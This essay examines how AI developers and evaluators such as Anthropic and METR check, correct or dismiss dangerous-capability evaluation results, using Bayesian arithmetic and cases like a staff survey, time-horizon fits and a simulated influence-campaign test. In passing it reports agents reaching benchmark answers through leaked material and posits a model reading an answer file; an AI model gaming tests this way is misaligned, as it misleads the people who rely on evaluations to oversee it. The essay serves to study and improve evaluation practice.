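Kelly (2008) defended looking harder at unwelcome results. A person who examines an unwelcome study closely may discover another explanation for its findings. That discovery becomes part of her evidence, and she would be unreasonable to ignore it just because she would not have looked for it in a study she liked. Scientists also spend more time on anomalies than on results they predicted, and few people think they should stop.

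Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that two people who both follow Bayes' rule can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. This can happen if the evidence also bears on something else they disagree about, such as the quality of its source. In the earlier example, one automatic grader marks two very hard tasks. When the model passes the second task, an engineer who gives the grader a 0.99 chance of working should raise her probability that the model is capable from 0.57 to 0.73, while a colleague who gives the grader a 0.9 chance should lower his from 0.41 to 0.35. They can disagree this way without making a mistake or having a stake in the answer.

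These arguments justify less than a developer might want. Koehler's argument, like that of Jern and his colleagues, depends on what a person believed beforehand, not what she hoped. A pass that staff thought unlikely is equally surprising whether or not it delays a launch, and a pass they expected isn't surprising, however unwelcome it is. Kelly's argument does cover flaws that someone found for a bad reason. But if she knows she looked for flaws in only one side of the evidence, that knowledge is also part of her evidence, and she should assume the other side has flaws too.

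People should also check good news when it surprises them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a trial in which biology experts worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, while users of the older Opus 4.5 had scored 0.61. It would be odd for a generally stronger model to help less. Anthropic volunteered a reason to doubt this reassuring comparison. The Opus 4.6 group had been given three days and the Opus 4.5 group four, which might explain some of the difference.

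Because people tend to expect what they hope for, surprise and disappointment usually come together. Renner, in *Biased Reasoning*, could separate them because she asked 590 people at health screenings in Berlin what cholesterol result they expected before they received it. They then rated the accuracy of the test from 1 to 7:

| Result | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.0 | 5.8 |
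| Bad | 5.9 | 5.2 |

People were noticeably more doubtful only when the news was both bad and unexpected. Disliking a result was therefore not enough to make them reject it. Surprise alone was not enough either, because they would then have doubted good surprises too, and the difference between 5.8 and 6.0 could easily be chance. However, Renner could not assign people to their results at random. Those who wrongly expected good news may have been closer to the cutoff, where a small measurement error changes the verdict, which would have given them a reason to doubt it.

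Six months later, Renner tested the same people again. When the new result contradicted the old one, people doubted it if it was bad or unexpectedly good. But they trusted good results they had expected just as much when those results contradicted the first test as when they matched it. A developer that expects its model to be below a threshold, and gets a score below it, is in the same position as people who got good results they expected.

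People sometimes trust unwelcome results about as much as welcome ones. In *How do people respond to self-test results?*, a survey of people who had used medical self-tests, 81.4% of the 108 with an abnormal result had confidence in it, compared with 78.1% of the 411 with a normal one. People who said they trusted a result may still have checked it, and many of them may have bought a test because they already suspected something. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume bias wherever there is a motive for it.

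Surprise can be hard to separate from disappointment. A team that has spent months hoping its model is harmless may have talked itself into a very low prior on the model passing a test of dangerous capability. If the model then passes, the team can truthfully say that it checked the result because it was surprising. This is one more reason to write down the prior, and the grounds for it, before the test.

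### Where a mistake would cost most

Another defence of uneven checking is that staff have limited time and should spend it where a wrong result would do the most damage. A false alarm can delay a useful model and burden it with safeguards it doesn't need, and customers bear some of the harm. When Anthropic strengthened its defences against cyber misuse for Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that blocking suspicious traffic could hinder legitimate research and some defensive security work.

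A false reassurance could do much more harm than a false alarm, because the thresholds exist to prevent catastrophes. With the figures used earlier, an alarm has a 0.39 chance of being false and a reassurance has a 0.04 chance, so an alarm is about ten times as likely to be mistaken. If both mistakes are equally harmful, staff should check the alarms first. If missing a capability does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm, they should check the reassuring results first, assuming that a check is equally good at exposing either mistake.

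For biological weapons, the ratio is very probably higher than ten. This argument therefore supports checking low scores harder than high ones, whereas developers have an incentive to do the reverse. It applies fully to a model just below the threshold, but not to a small model far below it. There might be only one chance in ten thousand that the small model has the capability despite its low scores, so checking them would waste time.

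Patients seem to understand this reasoning. Renner suggests that people looked closely at unexpectedly good cholesterol results because wrongly accepting one might lead them to stop protecting their health. But a mistake in either direction harms the patient, whereas a delay caused by a false alarm mostly harms the developer, and a missed capability would mostly harm strangers. A developer that counts only its own losses will conclude that false alarms are the worse mistake.

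### "We looked and found a flaw"

A flaw that staff find in a worrying result is weak evidence that the result is wrong if they would probably have found one in a correct result too. An AI evaluation has many parts that can go wrong, including the questions, answer key, grader, prompts, software and time limits. Suppose a test has twelve such parts, each with an independent 10% chance of containing something a determined critic could object to. A thorough search will then find at least one objection 72% of the time, even if the result is correct.

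A pass is misleading if the model doesn't have the capability. Suppose a search finds a flaw in 95% of misleading passes and 70% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio for finding a flaw is then 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. If a pass had raised the probability that the model has the capability to 0.61, finding a flaw should lower it only to 0.53.

Finding nothing would give the staff much more information. A search comes up empty for 30% of sound passes but only 5% of misleading ones, so an empty search should raise the probability that the pass is sound from 0.61 to 0.90. A team that orders a search has to be ready to accept that increase. But people who want to dismiss a result tend to treat an empty search as unfinished, like the participants who went on watching the paper strip.

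Even a flaw that clearly affected some answers may barely change the result. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A better method of detecting cheating had flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. On a single-agent version of the test, Anthropic simply marked three flagged answers wrong. Both corrections lowered scores that Anthropic presumably wanted to keep high.

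More specific flaws can be much stronger evidence. Suppose staff find in the logs that a model opened a file containing the answers, and they would expect to see this in 40% of misleading passes and 1% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 40. A developer that wants readers to discount a result should say what the flaw was and how often a sound result would have it too, because somebody would probably have found some flaw whether or not the result was sound.

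### Sixteen people and five follow-ups

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automated AI research, which it defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Most of its automated tests could no longer rule this out because they had reached *saturation*, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for a test to distinguish them. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out, and the model scored 0.612. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of sixteen of its technical staff.

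It asked them whether the model could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five participants whose answers had not ruled the threshold out. It explains that several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. Some, for example, thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had barely sped up their own work. According to Anthropic, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the same document, it summarised the survey as finding that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement.

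METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) added that one of the five had never directly given an answer that put the model below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to say that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%, and it expected Anthropic to correct its risk report accordingly.

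METR was concerned that people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey, but it classed this as a minor issue. From what Anthropic had told it, METR saw no reason to expect the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them. It was more troubled by the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. The wording may also have nudged people toward low answers, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

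Anthropic had a good reason to contact people who had contradicted themselves. But it contacted all five who had given the unwelcome answer, including any whose answers were consistent, and none of the eleven who had given the welcome one. Someone who said replacement was unlikely might also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher.

Checking only the yes answers in a survey can make the final count too low, even if every correction is genuine. Suppose that 4 of 16 people believe the model could replace a researcher, and that each person has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite of the answer they mean. On average, 3.2 of the four believers and 2.4 of the twelve others will say yes, for a total of 5.6. If the company then talks only to the people who said yes, the 2.4 who misread the question will change their answers, and the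 count will fall to 3.2. If it talks to all 16, it will also find the average of 0.8 believers who said no by mistake, and the count will be 4, which is correct.

The same model also limits how much the follow-up could have distorted the real survey. If the conversations only cleared up misunderstandings, four believers could not all be missing from the final count unless all four had misread the question, which has a probability of less than 0.2%. A final count of zero or one would then be fairly good evidence that there were not many believers. But Anthropic says that some people became more pessimistic on reflection, which is different from correcting a misreading. Nobody invited the other eleven to reflect, and some of them might have become more optimistic.

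Several facts count against the harshest reading of this episode. Anthropic published the original split of eleven, three and two, which outsiders needed in order to raise the objection. It had set no cutoff in advance, but said it would expect a model over the threshold to get many yeses across most or all areas of its work, and five out of sixteen might not have met that description. It said its case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It also prepared the report on sabotage risks that would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold, so it gained less from a low count than it otherwise might have. METR, using other evidence, agreed that the risk was very low.

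The scrutiny was selective, but there is little sign that it changed the outcome. Anthropic could easily have avoided the problem by sending eleven more messages, or at least by contacting everyone whose answers seemed inconsistent, whichever way they pointed. Participants' estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so Anthropic could also have followed up with anyone near the top of that range who thought replacement unlikely.

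### When the low score is the unwelcome one

On most AI tests, developers hope for high scores and take a second look at the low ones. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, January 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored only 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of published scientific papers. A researcher at the company investigated and found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and let the model work through less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%.

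The faults were real, and 96.12 is clearly a reasonable way to write 96.124991. But part of the improvement came from the change of software, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the original shortfall was grading error. Probably no one would have examined the grader so closely if the first score had been 95%. The correction is sound, but this way of choosing which tests to examine has the same weakness as the staff survey, in the opposite direction.

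If CORE-Bench had measured a dangerous capability, a score of 42% would have been good news. The grader would have been just as strict and the software just as restrictive, but nobody would have been disappointed enough to investigate, and the developer might have reported less than half of what the model could do. Dangerous capability evaluations use graders and software of the same general kind, so their low scores could be wrong for the same reasons.

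In one of its tests for automated research, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster, and its score depended heavily on the software setup. With Anthropic's standard setup, its best result was a 190-fold speedup, just short of the 200-fold mark that the company equates with about eight hours of expert work. With an experimental setup, it reached 427-fold, well past the mark for forty hours. Anthropic reported both figures and took the difference as a sign that its tools, more than the model, were limiting the score. A developer that tried only the standard setup would have had the lower score and no particular reason to question it.

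## Evidence of the flaw that does not depend on the result

The first mark of an honest correction is that the evidence for the flaw does not depend on the result. Such evidence could convince someone who had never seen the model's score that the flaw exists, and show them roughly how much it changes scores and in which direction. Anthropic checked the CORE-Bench grader because of a disappointing score, but anyone can see that the grader was wrong to reject 96.12 without knowing what the model scored or what people hoped it would score.

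This definition applies to the evidence regardless of why people looked for it. Staff may find a flaw during a routine check or in a panic the night before a launch, and the evidence can be equally good in either case.

### Three ways to arrive at a flaw

In the story of the virus questions, two virologists listed eight errors in the answer key before anyone ran the new model, so nobody could suspect them of inventing the flaw to explain the score away. The team with the launch date found the same errors only because the score was unwelcome, but it could still demonstrate them by checking the key against a virology textbook. A team that never opened the key, and reasoned that something must be wrong with the questions because its model could not possibly be this good at virology, would only be inferring a flaw from the result.

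A flaw demonstrated after the result can be as well supported as one recorded in advance. Suppose, as before, that the prior probability of the capability is 0.2 and the test has a 0.9 chance of being sound. Suppose also that an inspection finds a particular fault in 95% of flawed tests and wrongly reports it in 1% of sound ones. If staff inspect the test first and find the fault, the probability that the test is flawed rises from 0.10 to 0.91, and then to 0.95 when the model passes. If the model passes first, that probability rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and then to 0.95 when the inspection finds the fault. Either way, the model ends with a 0.22 probability of having the capability, barely above the prior.

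Inspecting a test after the score is known makes no difference if the inspection would have come out the same whatever the model had scored. But an inspector who knows the score and wants the launch to go ahead may be too quick to call a sound question ambiguous. If that raises the rate of mistaken findings from 1% to 30%, an inspection after the pass raises the probability of a flaw only to 0.40. This kind of bias has much more room to affect a complaint that the questions are unrealistic than a finding that an answer key contains a wrong entry.

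The team that merely infers a flaw has to stop at 0.18, because the pass is its only evidence.

### Ad hoc rescues

Philosophers call the third team's move an *ad hoc* rescue because it adds an assumption only to save a belief from the evidence against it. Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), accepted that scientists often have to add assumptions when a prediction fails, but he allowed only those that make the whole theory easier to refute. "Something must be wrong with the test" fails this requirement, since a developer could say it after any pass. "The model saw these questions in training" meets it, because it implies that the model should do worse on new questions. OpenAI suspected something similar when Astra scored 100%, but the model then did well on new tasks too.

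Popper's own example of an ad hoc assumption was FitzGerald and Lorentz's proposal that moving objects shrink slightly along their direction of travel. The two physicists had proposed this to explain why an experiment failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Popper thought the assumption had no further testable consequences, but Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did, and Popper conceded the point. An assumption invented purely to rescue a theory can still be testable, so it is better to ask what else the assumption implies than why somebody proposed it.

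Imre Lakatos (1970) imagined a physicist who sees a planet stray from the path Newton's theory predicts. The physicist blames an unseen second planet. When no telescope can find it, he blames a cloud of dust for hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he blames a magnetic field for disturbing the satellite's instruments. Lakatos did not think any single step was irrational. He called such a series progressive if it predicted new facts and some of them were confirmed, and degenerating if it only explained facts that were already known. The launch-date team also went from one suspicion to the next, but its last search found something.

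A rescue of this kind can also be true. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an undetected particle because energy seemed to vanish in some radioactive decays, and he called the idea a desperate remedy. Experimenters detected the particle, now called the neutrino, in 1956. Developers who only infer a flaw may also be right, but they can't claim the support of a demonstration until somebody produces one.

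The philosopher John Worrall argued that whether a fact supports a hypothesis depends on whether scientists used the fact to build the hypothesis, and much less on when they learned of it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure in 1915, and in Worrall's view this strongly supported the theory because Einstein had not set any quantity in it to match Mercury. Someone who uses an observation to set a quantity in a theory can't then cite the match as evidence.

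Developers can make this mistake when they estimate the size of a flaw. Suppose staff know that a grader is too generous but not by how much, and they settle on five points because that would explain the score. The agreement between the flaw and the score would be evidence only if they had estimated the size without relying on the score, for example by regrading old answers by hand and finding that the grader adds five points on average.

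### Sixty nanoseconds

Anyone correcting a result therefore has to show that the flaw exists, that it pushes scores in the right direction, and that it is large enough to produce the result. A flaw that lowers scores can't explain a high one. The eight errors in the answer key had added four points, so correcting them moves the score from 64 to 60, below the threshold of 62. If the threshold had been 50, the same correction would have left the score above it.

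Physicists on the OPERA experiment met both conditions after a well-known false alarm. In September 2011 they announced that neutrinos sent from CERN to their detector in central Italy, about 730 kilometres away, seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. This would mean the neutrinos had travelled faster than light, which contradicts special relativity. The result also fitted badly with observations from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star reached the earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA measured, those neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light, although they had much less energy than OPERA's.

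The team had already spent months looking for a mistake, and it kept looking because the result was hard to believe. It found two faults in the timing equipment, which presumably nobody would have rechecked that winter if the neutrinos had arrived on time.

An optical fibre carried a time signal from a GPS receiver to the detector's master clock. Its connector was not screwed in properly, so the signal took about 73 nanoseconds longer than it should have. This made the clock run late, so the arrival times it recorded for the neutrinos were too early. The clock also ticked slightly too fast between synchronisations, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 15 nanoseconds later than they did. Together, the two faults made the neutrinos look about 58 nanoseconds early, which is almost the whole anomaly.

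The team could measure these faults without neutrinos, by timing the signal with the connector loose and then tight, and by comparing the clock with a better one. It did not have to work backwards from the 60 nanoseconds to get 73 or 15, so the close agreement counted as evidence in Worrall's sense. In the corrected measurement, published in 2012, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the uncertainty, and other experiments confirmed that they did not travel faster than light.

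In February 2012, CERN disclosed both suspected faults and explained that they shifted the measured arrival time in opposite directions. Correcting the clock error alone would have made the neutrinos look about 75 nanoseconds early, which would have made the result harder to explain. If the team had found only the loose connector, the neutrinos would have looked about 12 nanoseconds late, close enough to zero that a less careful team might have stopped there.

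When an experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light in September 2011, many physicists were sure there was a mistake before anyone could identify one. They were right to infer a flaw. Suppose they gave faster-than-light neutrinos one chance in a million, thought there was a 10% chance of a serious timing fault, and expected only one such fault in a hundred to produce a result like this. The odds in favour of a fault would still be more than a thousand to one. AI developers can use this argument only if they have comparably strong reasons to think their model lacks the capability that the evaluation appears to show.

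### A penalty on steep curves

A correction METR made in March 2026 is easier to examine than most because METR has published its data, its code and much of its reasoning. The correction concerned the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person up to about 30 hours.

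To estimate a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer. The formula can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The slope, *β*, determines how sharply success falls around that point. METR said it chose the *h* and *β* that made the model's actual successes and failures most probable.

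Until 3 March, the code scored each possible curve by multiplying a measure of how well it fitted the data by 10, then subtracting *β*². A steep curve therefore had to fit better than a shallow one to be chosen, so every model's curve came out a little too flat. METR fixed this by raising the multiplier to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

That description of the mistake doesn't mention a model's score. Someone who had never heard of Claude could have found the mistake by comparing the code with the stated method.

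The penalty flattened the slope of the fitted curves, and this error raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, and there are so many of these tasks that any fitted curve has to pass close to that point. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 4 hours, and with a flatter slope of 0.8, it does so at about 5 hours 40 minutes. If a weak model succeeds at only 20% of the same tasks, a slope of 1 puts its 50% point at 15 minutes, and a slope of 0.8 puts it at less than 11.

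According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. The forum commenter tdko said that Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to 12. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed 80% of the time, generally rose, because steeper curves stay high for longer before they drop.

METR's note on the mistake does not explain who noticed it or what made them look. The dated log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that the correction came eleven days after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained that the penalty made little difference while there were plenty of data, but moved the 50% mark as models approached the limits of the task suite.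 She concluded that you should "always look at your data on a graph". It seems quite likely that the startling estimate for Opus 4.6 led somebody to the mistake. If so, METR demonstrated the flaw after the result had prompted someone to look for it, but that doesn't weaken the evidence for the flaw, just as it didn't for OPERA's loose connector.

METR also already knew that its method used penalties of this kind. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had checked that the growth of time horizons was not sensitive to them, but even the best model then had a horizon of only about an hour. A flaw too small to matter for one result may matter for another, so staff have to check its size again for each result they want to correct.

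The size condition also limits what anyone can conclude from the correction. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12, which is still more than twice as long, so a sceptic could not use the mistake to dismiss the improvement between the two models.

### Other choices METR could have made

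After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices in its analysis that might matter as much. It concentrated on Opus 4.6, whose estimate depended most on those choices because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Several reasonable alternatives gave it a much shorter horizon:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| With the penalty on steep curves | about 14.5 hours |
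| Without the penalty (METR's corrected estimate) | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | a little over 8 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but models occasionally do. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. A measure of ability should not go down when performance improves, so METR could establish this flaw without any view on how capable Opus 4.6 ought to be.

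The adjustment for task lengths addresses a different problem, which is that the tasks rated longest are likely to include many overestimates, and these inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. METR simulated adding more error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no error. The result is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

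METR disclosed part of this problem before it published any estimate for Opus 4.6. When it released the current set of tasks in January 2026, it said that people had completed timed runs of only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and that the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In the same month, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that the lack of long tasks was becoming a problem and that a more flexible curve would be better. Both doubts came before the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, so METR could not have invented them to explain it away. METR was less specific in advance about where estimates would stop being reliable. Its warning about measurements above 16 hours appeared in May, on the same day as its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

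The fall in Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes is the result most tempting to misuse. It comes from leaving out the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public, which a developer could have trained a model on, deliberately or not. Leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. Contamination would have inflated the original estimate, so it could explain the larger drop, but the drop alone doesn't show that it happened.

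METR found that the gap came almost entirely from a few tasks in machine-learning research engineering. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR suspected that the gap mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can change an estimate. It published the lower figure because using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice, but it did not adopt that figure. Claiming that the public tasks must have leaked, when the checks had found no sign of it, would have been an ad hoc rescue.

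### Choosing among true flaws

With this many real flaws to choose from, a motivated analyst doesn't need to invent one. Someone who wanted Opus 4.6 to have a horizon below eight hours could pick the adjustment for task lengths and write a report in which every sentence was accurate. They would have chosen which flaw to mention based on the result, even though the evidence for the flaw didn't depend on it.

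Someone who wanted a higher number could do the same. METR measures a task's length by the times of the people who finish it, and leaves out those who try and fail. If many people fail, the task is probably harder than those times indicate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that taking the failed attempts into account raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. A rise of that size would put Opus 4.6 at 15 to 18 hours, at or above the estimate METR had just corrected.

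The best remedy is for the evaluator to publish every reasonable variant of the analysis, with the evidence for each, so that readers can see how a different choice would have changed the result. METR did much of this, but its list was lopsided, since most of the variants it calculated lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. It named the problem of failed human attempts but said that dealing with it was not feasible for that post. Because METR had disclosed this and made its data public, someone else could do the calculation later.

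"Reasonable" is a matter of judgement, so an analyst can also slant the list. One way to guard against this is to compare how well the variants predict held-back data. METR repeatedly removed a family of similar tasks, fitted each kind of curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the missing family. The version with the same slope for every model did best. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a more flexible curve, which also predicted better than METR's method. It implied that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This kind of comparison selects the analysis that predicts best, whether it makes a model look strong or weak.

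Another protection is to check which conclusions hold in every variant of the analysis. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in all of them, so a claim about the pace of progress is much safer than one about a particular model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, which includes every figure in the table.

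If a developer had set a threshold at a time horizon of four hours, Opus 4.6 would be above it in every row, and no choice among these flaws could change the verdict. With a threshold of eight hours, the model would be above it in some rows and below it in others. If the developer then reported only the 7 hours 11 minutes, the figure would be true, but the developer's choice of row would have determined whether the model fell below the threshold.

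## Applying the same correction to reassuring results

The second mark of an honest correction is that the developer applies it to every result the flaw affects, including the reassuring ones. That is why the staff who had the answer key checked early also regraded last year's model, even though the model was already in use and the correction raised its score above the line.

The arithmetic shows why the same correction must apply to reassuring results. With the figures used earlier, staff who lower their trust in a test from 0.9 to 0.3 after a model passes it should lower the probability that the model has the capability from 0.61 to 0.29. If an older model failed the same test, the same change in trust raises its probability from 0.04 to 0.13. A developer that makes only the first change is trusting one test at two different levels. The older model, which may already be on sale, is more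 than three times as likely to have the capability as the developer believes.

Treating results equally can mean adjusting them differently, because the same flaw can weaken one result and strengthen another. If the answers to a test leaked into a model's training data, a pass deserves less weight, but a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it failed even with the answers available. A developer therefore has to work out how the flaw affects each result separately, and publish the conclusion whichever way it comes out.

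Anthropic often does something like this when it updates a test, by publishing new figures for its earlier models too. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had refused 95.24% of malicious requests in a coding test and Claude Mythos 5 only 90.25%. In July, after further updates, it put Opus 4.8 at 89.42%, slightly behind Mythos 5. It put Opus 5 at 89.0% in July but only 83.6% in September. In notes under the July and September tables, Anthropic attributes such differences to evaluation updates but doesn't describe the updates. Readers can see that Anthropic revised reassuring figures too, but they can't tell whether the revisions were sound.

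### An influence campaign in July and September

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns is a harder case. In September, Anthropic cited a limit of the test as a reason to doubt an unwelcome score, but the test had the same limit in July, when the score was welcome.

In the test, a helpful-only model runs a covert political campaign of several weeks on simulated social media. It obtains accounts, posts messages and tracks how they do, while the simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how fast it can act. In one scenario it must discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it must inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three sizes and reports the median score, out of 32 points, at the largest size.

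Anthropic made the test harder just before it tried Opus 5 in July. The model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could open accounts, and its operator might change the campaign's aim halfway through. Opus 5 scored 23.5 on the voting scenario and 26.0 on the polarisation scenario. Anthropic judged it "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" and thought it would need substantial human direction for many of the steps.

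Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored 29.5 and 28.5 on the same test. These scores fell within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships on its own, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

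Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. It thought the test was saturated, with the model at or near the highest level the simulation could measure. It also pointed out that Claude had played the people the campaign targeted, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or whether any change in their beliefs would last.

The July test also had simulated targets. Anthropic described the simulation at the time but did not present it as a limit on what the scores could show, and did not mention saturation. It had not mentioned either limit in June, when it used low scores on an older version of the test to conclude that Mythos 5 had not crossed Tier 2. In September it reprinted Opus 5's scores next to those of Mythos 5.1 but did not discuss whether its new doubts affected the reprinted scores.

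The published definition of Tier 2 also grew between June and September. In June, Anthropic defined it only as running a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. The requirement about relationships, trust and lasting beliefs first appeared in the September card. Anthropic may have shortened the definition in June, so the difference doesn't prove that it moved the threshold. But readers of the June card had reason to think that running such an operation was enough for Tier 2, and they learned otherwise only after a model had scored in the Tier 2 range.

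None of the three cards gives that range, but the two verdicts limit where it can start. If the same range applies to both scenarios, it must start above Opus 5's 26.0 and no higher than Mythos 5.1's 28.5. Opus 5 was then at most 2.5 points below the range on the polarisation scenario, which is close for a model supposedly well below it. If Anthropic averages the two scenarios, the gap was at most 4.25 points. Anthropic may have relied more on how much help Opus 5 needed than on its points, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the range.

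### A test of one half of the threshold

There is a good argument for treating the two results differently. Tier 2 requires a model both to run the operation and to work on real people, and the test mainly measures whether it can run the operation. A model that can't keep its accounts from being banned is below Tier 2 however persuasive it is, but one that can may still be below Tier 2, because nobody has seen its effect on real people. Low scores would then nearly rule out Tier 2, while high scores would leave it open.

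The defence also fits Anthropic's July conclusion that Opus 5 needed a person's help with operational steps. Finding a phone number is much the same task whether or not the people who later read the posts are real.

Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of having Tier 2 capability before the test. A model with the capability gets a high score 95% of the time, and a model without it gets one 50% of the time, perhaps because many models can run a campaign that would persuade nobody. A low score lowers the probability to about 0.04, and a high score raises it to about 0.45. So Anthropic could consistently have found the July result very reassuring and the September result hard to interpret, as long as it let the September result raise its concern somewhat.

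This defence depends on capable models almost always scoring high, which might not happen with simulated targets. The simulated people could be more suspicious than real ones, or the simulated platforms quicker to ban accounts. If only 70% of capable models scored high, a low score would leave the probability at 0.20 instead of 0.04, and July's result would lose most of its reassurance. In September, Anthropic warned that success against simulated targets may not carry over to real people. The July card should have warned that failure may not carry over either.

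Mowshowitz objected that the model had passed the test and Anthropic had dismissed the result. He argued that Anthropic should respond to a saturated test by building a better one, and should treat Mythos 5.1 as having reached Tier 2 until it has built one. He also noted that a developer can never conclusively find that a model has passed if it doesn't run a test whose result would count.

He is right about that. As long as Claude played all the targets, no score could have established the half of Tier 2 that concerns real people, and Anthropic could have said so before it ran Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had written in July that even a perfect score would be inconclusive, the September verdict would have looked like a rule being applied rather than an excuse.

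But his demand to treat the model as Tier 2 is a rule for acting under uncertainty, so one can accept it and still agree that the evidence is inconclusive. At 0.45, the model is not clearly above or below the threshold. Anthropic also gave the scores some weight. It wrote that the helpful-only model had shown it could operate a campaign, and that the company was strengthening its safeguards and developing a more realistic test.

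Anthropic had not replaced the simulation when it published its next system card, for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later. It reported that a helpful-only version of the model was better at running a simulated influence operation than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. If simulated targets make a high score inconclusive, they make this model's score inconclusive too, along with any model's low score.

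### What a ceiling hides

Anthropic's other reason, saturation, can mean two things that affect the evidence very differently.

A bathroom scale that goes up to 150 kilograms gives the same reading for a person who weighs 150 and one who weighs 190. If the needle reaches the end, the person weighs at least 150, and the scale's limit is no reason to think they weigh less. Similarly, if a capability test's ceiling is above the threshold, a model that reaches the ceiling has probably crossed the threshold, but the developer doesn't know by how much.

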